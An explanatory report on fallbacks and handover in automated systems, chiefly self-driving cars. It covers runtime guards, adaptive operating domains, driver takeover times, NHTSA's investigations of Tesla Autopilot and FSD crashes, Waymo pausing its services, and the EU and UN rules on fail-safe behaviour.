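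The car's guard still needs an accurate distance to the lorry. If the camera software reports 60 metres when the lorry is 35 metres away, both controllers use the wrong number and the car crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car is difficult to build without using machine learning to perceive other vehicles. They suggest using different kinds of perception and several layers of defence, which reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

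The proof also holds only within certain limits. On ice, the same brakes might slow the car at only 1 metre per second squared, and it would need 200 metres to stop. A switching rule that assumes 5 metres per second squared would act far too late, even though its code was correct.

### Continuing with less

A car with weak brakes can drive more slowly. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) proposes shrinking a vehicle's ODD while it drives, to match what it can still do. In the paper's example, a car can brake with up to 3 kilonewtons of force, and its ODD requires no more than 2. The car can continue as before if a fault lowers the maximum to 2.3, but if the maximum falls to 1.5, part of the ODD is no longer safe, and the system restricts itself to situations that need at most 0.98.

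Mut and colleagues lower a car's top speed in proportion to the lost braking force. This is more cautious than their formula requires, since the braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If the braking force halves, a car can keep the same braking distance by reducing its speed by 29 per cent rather than 50. They tested the idea in a driving simulator with top speeds of 5 and 2 metres per second. The car avoided a collision in both runs but reached its goal in only one, so the test shows the drawback of caution more clearly than the gain in safety.

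Slowing down can also compensate for a shorter detection range. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 90 metres from a speed of 30 metres per second. If dirt on the lens cuts its detection range to 45 metres, it can still stop in time from about 20 metres per second. But the car has to detect that its range has halved, and it becomes a hazard if the traffic behind it continues at full speed.

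### Declining a single case

A program that reads scans can refer the ones it is unsure about to a doctor and read the rest itself. If a wrong answer costs £1,000 and a doctor's review costs £20, it should refer any scan on which its chance of error exceeds 2 per cent.

Suppose a program that reads medical scans makes errors on 50 of 1,000. If it refers the 100 scans it is least sure of to doctors, and those include 30 of its errors, its error rate on the other 900 falls from 5 to 2.2 per cent. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the referred scans will include only about 5 of them, and the error rate on the rest will stay at about 5 per cent. Confidence often becomes less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so referral may work least well when it is most needed. A sudden change in the patients could also raise referrals from 100 to 400 a day, more than the doctors may have time to read.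 A moving self-driving car cannot refer a scene to a person, because it has to act immediately.

### Handing over to a person

In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. At 30 metres per second, a car travels between 57 and 771 metres in that time. An average would hide the slowest drivers, who need the most warning. After taking the wheel, the driver still has to work out what is happening on the road.

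People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double-length jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A driver who supervises reliable automation has a similar task, and months of uneventful trips also give the driver reason to think watching is unnecessary. Better automation can therefore make the driver worse at taking over when it fails.

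Tesla's driver-assistance systems provide the largest published body of evidence from real roads. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must constantly supervise it and may have to take over without being asked.

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a report by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, the cars recorded that all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, so hands on the wheel were evidently a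 poor measure of attention. Nine of those 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and four of the nine gave none at all.

A larger analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), found the same pattern. In 109 crashes in which a Tesla ran into something ahead, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard:

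| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82 per cent of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. This shows that several seconds of clear view are not always enough for a driver to take over. The figures can't show how often handover fails, because crash data leave out drivers who took over in time to avoid a crash.

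Drivers can also take over by accident. In 55 crashes, the driver apparently switched off Autosteer without noticing by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. 43 of these crashes came within five seconds. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted manual steering and then switched off, whereas the systems it tested from other makers let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.

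### Autopilot outside its intended roads

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven crashes at emergency scenes. It then widened the investigation and closely reviewed 191 crashes, setting aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because it had too little information. In about a quarter of the other 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver had used Autopilot where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on roads other than limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. Fortune (2022) reported that other manufacturers restricted their systems to divided highways with limited access. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue rules, had recommended limits on where Autopilot would work.

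NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. Its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sorts 467 of them into three groups. In 211, the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to. These included all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. In another 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on wet surfaces, and in 111 it left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off Autopilot's steering. NHTSA concluded that weak checks on the driver, combined with loose limits on where Autopilot would operate, had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do.

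One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023 on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, when a Model Y struck the side of a lorry turning across its path. Tesla had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where no lorry should cross. A car can easily check the type of road with a satellite receiver and a map, so the continued use of Autopilot on other roads is due more to Tesla's choice than to any difficulty in detecting them.

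Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to update their software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

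NHTSA soon doubted that this remedy was enough. In 2024 it opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, after 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA noted in a later letter that the crashes fell into all three of the earlier groups.

Tesla carried out the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* reported that the company maintained its customers were far safer when they could choose where to use Autopilot. In the last quarter of 2022, Tesla counted one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.4 million miles without it.

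The type of road could account for most of that difference. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and all cars crash once in 5 million miles on highways and once in 1 million elsewhere. If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of other miles are on highways, cars would crash once in 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and once in 1.3 million without it. NHTSA adds that Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. This undercounts crashes in both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap. Tesla may be right that Autopilot helps attentive drivers on suitable roads, but its figures don't show that Autopilot helps on other roads.

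### Whether the car notices that its cameras are failing

Tesla's other system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers on city streets but still needs constant supervision. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information, and that people drive with their eyes. Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras and to warn the driver.

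NHTSA opened an investigation of that software in October 2024 because of four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

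The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents, and believed that limitations in Tesla's data labelling could have led to under-reporting.

The nine crashes among three million cars are better evidence of how the handover to the driver failed than of how often it fails. The handover depended on a warning, which depended on software that judged the camera's own images, and in these crashes the warning came too late or not at all. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility.

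In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Musk's public statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" matches what the system can do. These are questions rather than findings, and Tesla may have good answers to some of them.

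The agency also wants to know what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms about visibility, since a detector that reacts less often to harmless glare may also miss more dangerous glare. NHTSA had separately investigated unneeded braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed that investigation on the day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's record therefore suggests that missed hazards have done more harm in these cars than false alarms, which supports making the detector more sensitive.

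The visibility investigation was still under way in October 2026. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from federal filings, whose redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

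### Narrowing the envelope

An operator can also respond by using the system in fewer conditions. Waymo did this twice in 2026. After one of its driverless taxis encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, the company issued a software recall and suspended services while engineers worked on the problem. It also paused highway trips across the United States while it updated the software to handle construction zones better, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

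A company that suspends its self-driving cars when forecasters warn of floods doesn't need the cars to judge the depth of the water, which is useful because their cameras show only the surface. But the company also loses days on which the cars could have driven normally. If a city's roads flood on 10 days a year and forecasters issue warnings on 25, including all 10, it loses 15 such days.

Waymo could withdraw its cars from highways because it runs the fleet. Tesla's customers decide where to drive their cars, so Tesla would have to override them to do the same. Neither company can exclude conditions that nobody has thought of. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were operating in 15 American cities by August 2026 and kept encountering situations they were not prepared for. In such cases, the operator restricts the operating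 conditions only after something has gone wrong.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, in the system or its surroundings, and says they can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Providers must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. These duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

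United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The system has to detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and alert the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds after the alert before it begins to stop the car. Ten seconds would have been enough for many of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator but not for the slowest. The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after sale, as it did with Tesla.

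### How much caution is safe

If driving on past a real hazard injures someone once in 20 times, and stopping in the road injures someone once in 10,000 times, a car should stop whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1 in 500. It should therefore stop even if 98 per cent of its detector's alarms are false. This is a reasonable case for the caution that Waymo built into its cars.

But the risk of stopping depends on how many other cars have stopped. When hundreds of taxis wait for remote confirmation at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, they can block ambulances and one another. If the risk of injury from each stop rises to 1 in 200, a car should stop only when the chance of a real hazard exceeds 10 per cent. The same alarm that justified stopping before no longer does. A car can't detect this change from its own surroundings alone, so it needs information about the rest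 of the fleet.

Operators can fairly object that taking their cars off the road also puts people at risk. According to SlashGear, Waymo's own data show fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers have over the same distance in the same cities. If that is right, some of the passengers Waymo turns away will travel less safely. But the figure is an average over mostly ordinary days, so it is little help in judging how the cars would perform in an earthquake. City officials have to plan for earthquakes, and they must also deal with harms that a company's crash record leaves out, such as an emergency crew arriving late.

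Two independent engineers, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Koopman said that regulators should require an operator that has mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. A permit tied to fleet size would address the risk that grows with each added car, which tests of a single vehicle cannot measure. It would do less for a fleet like Tesla's, where each car's fallback is its own driver.
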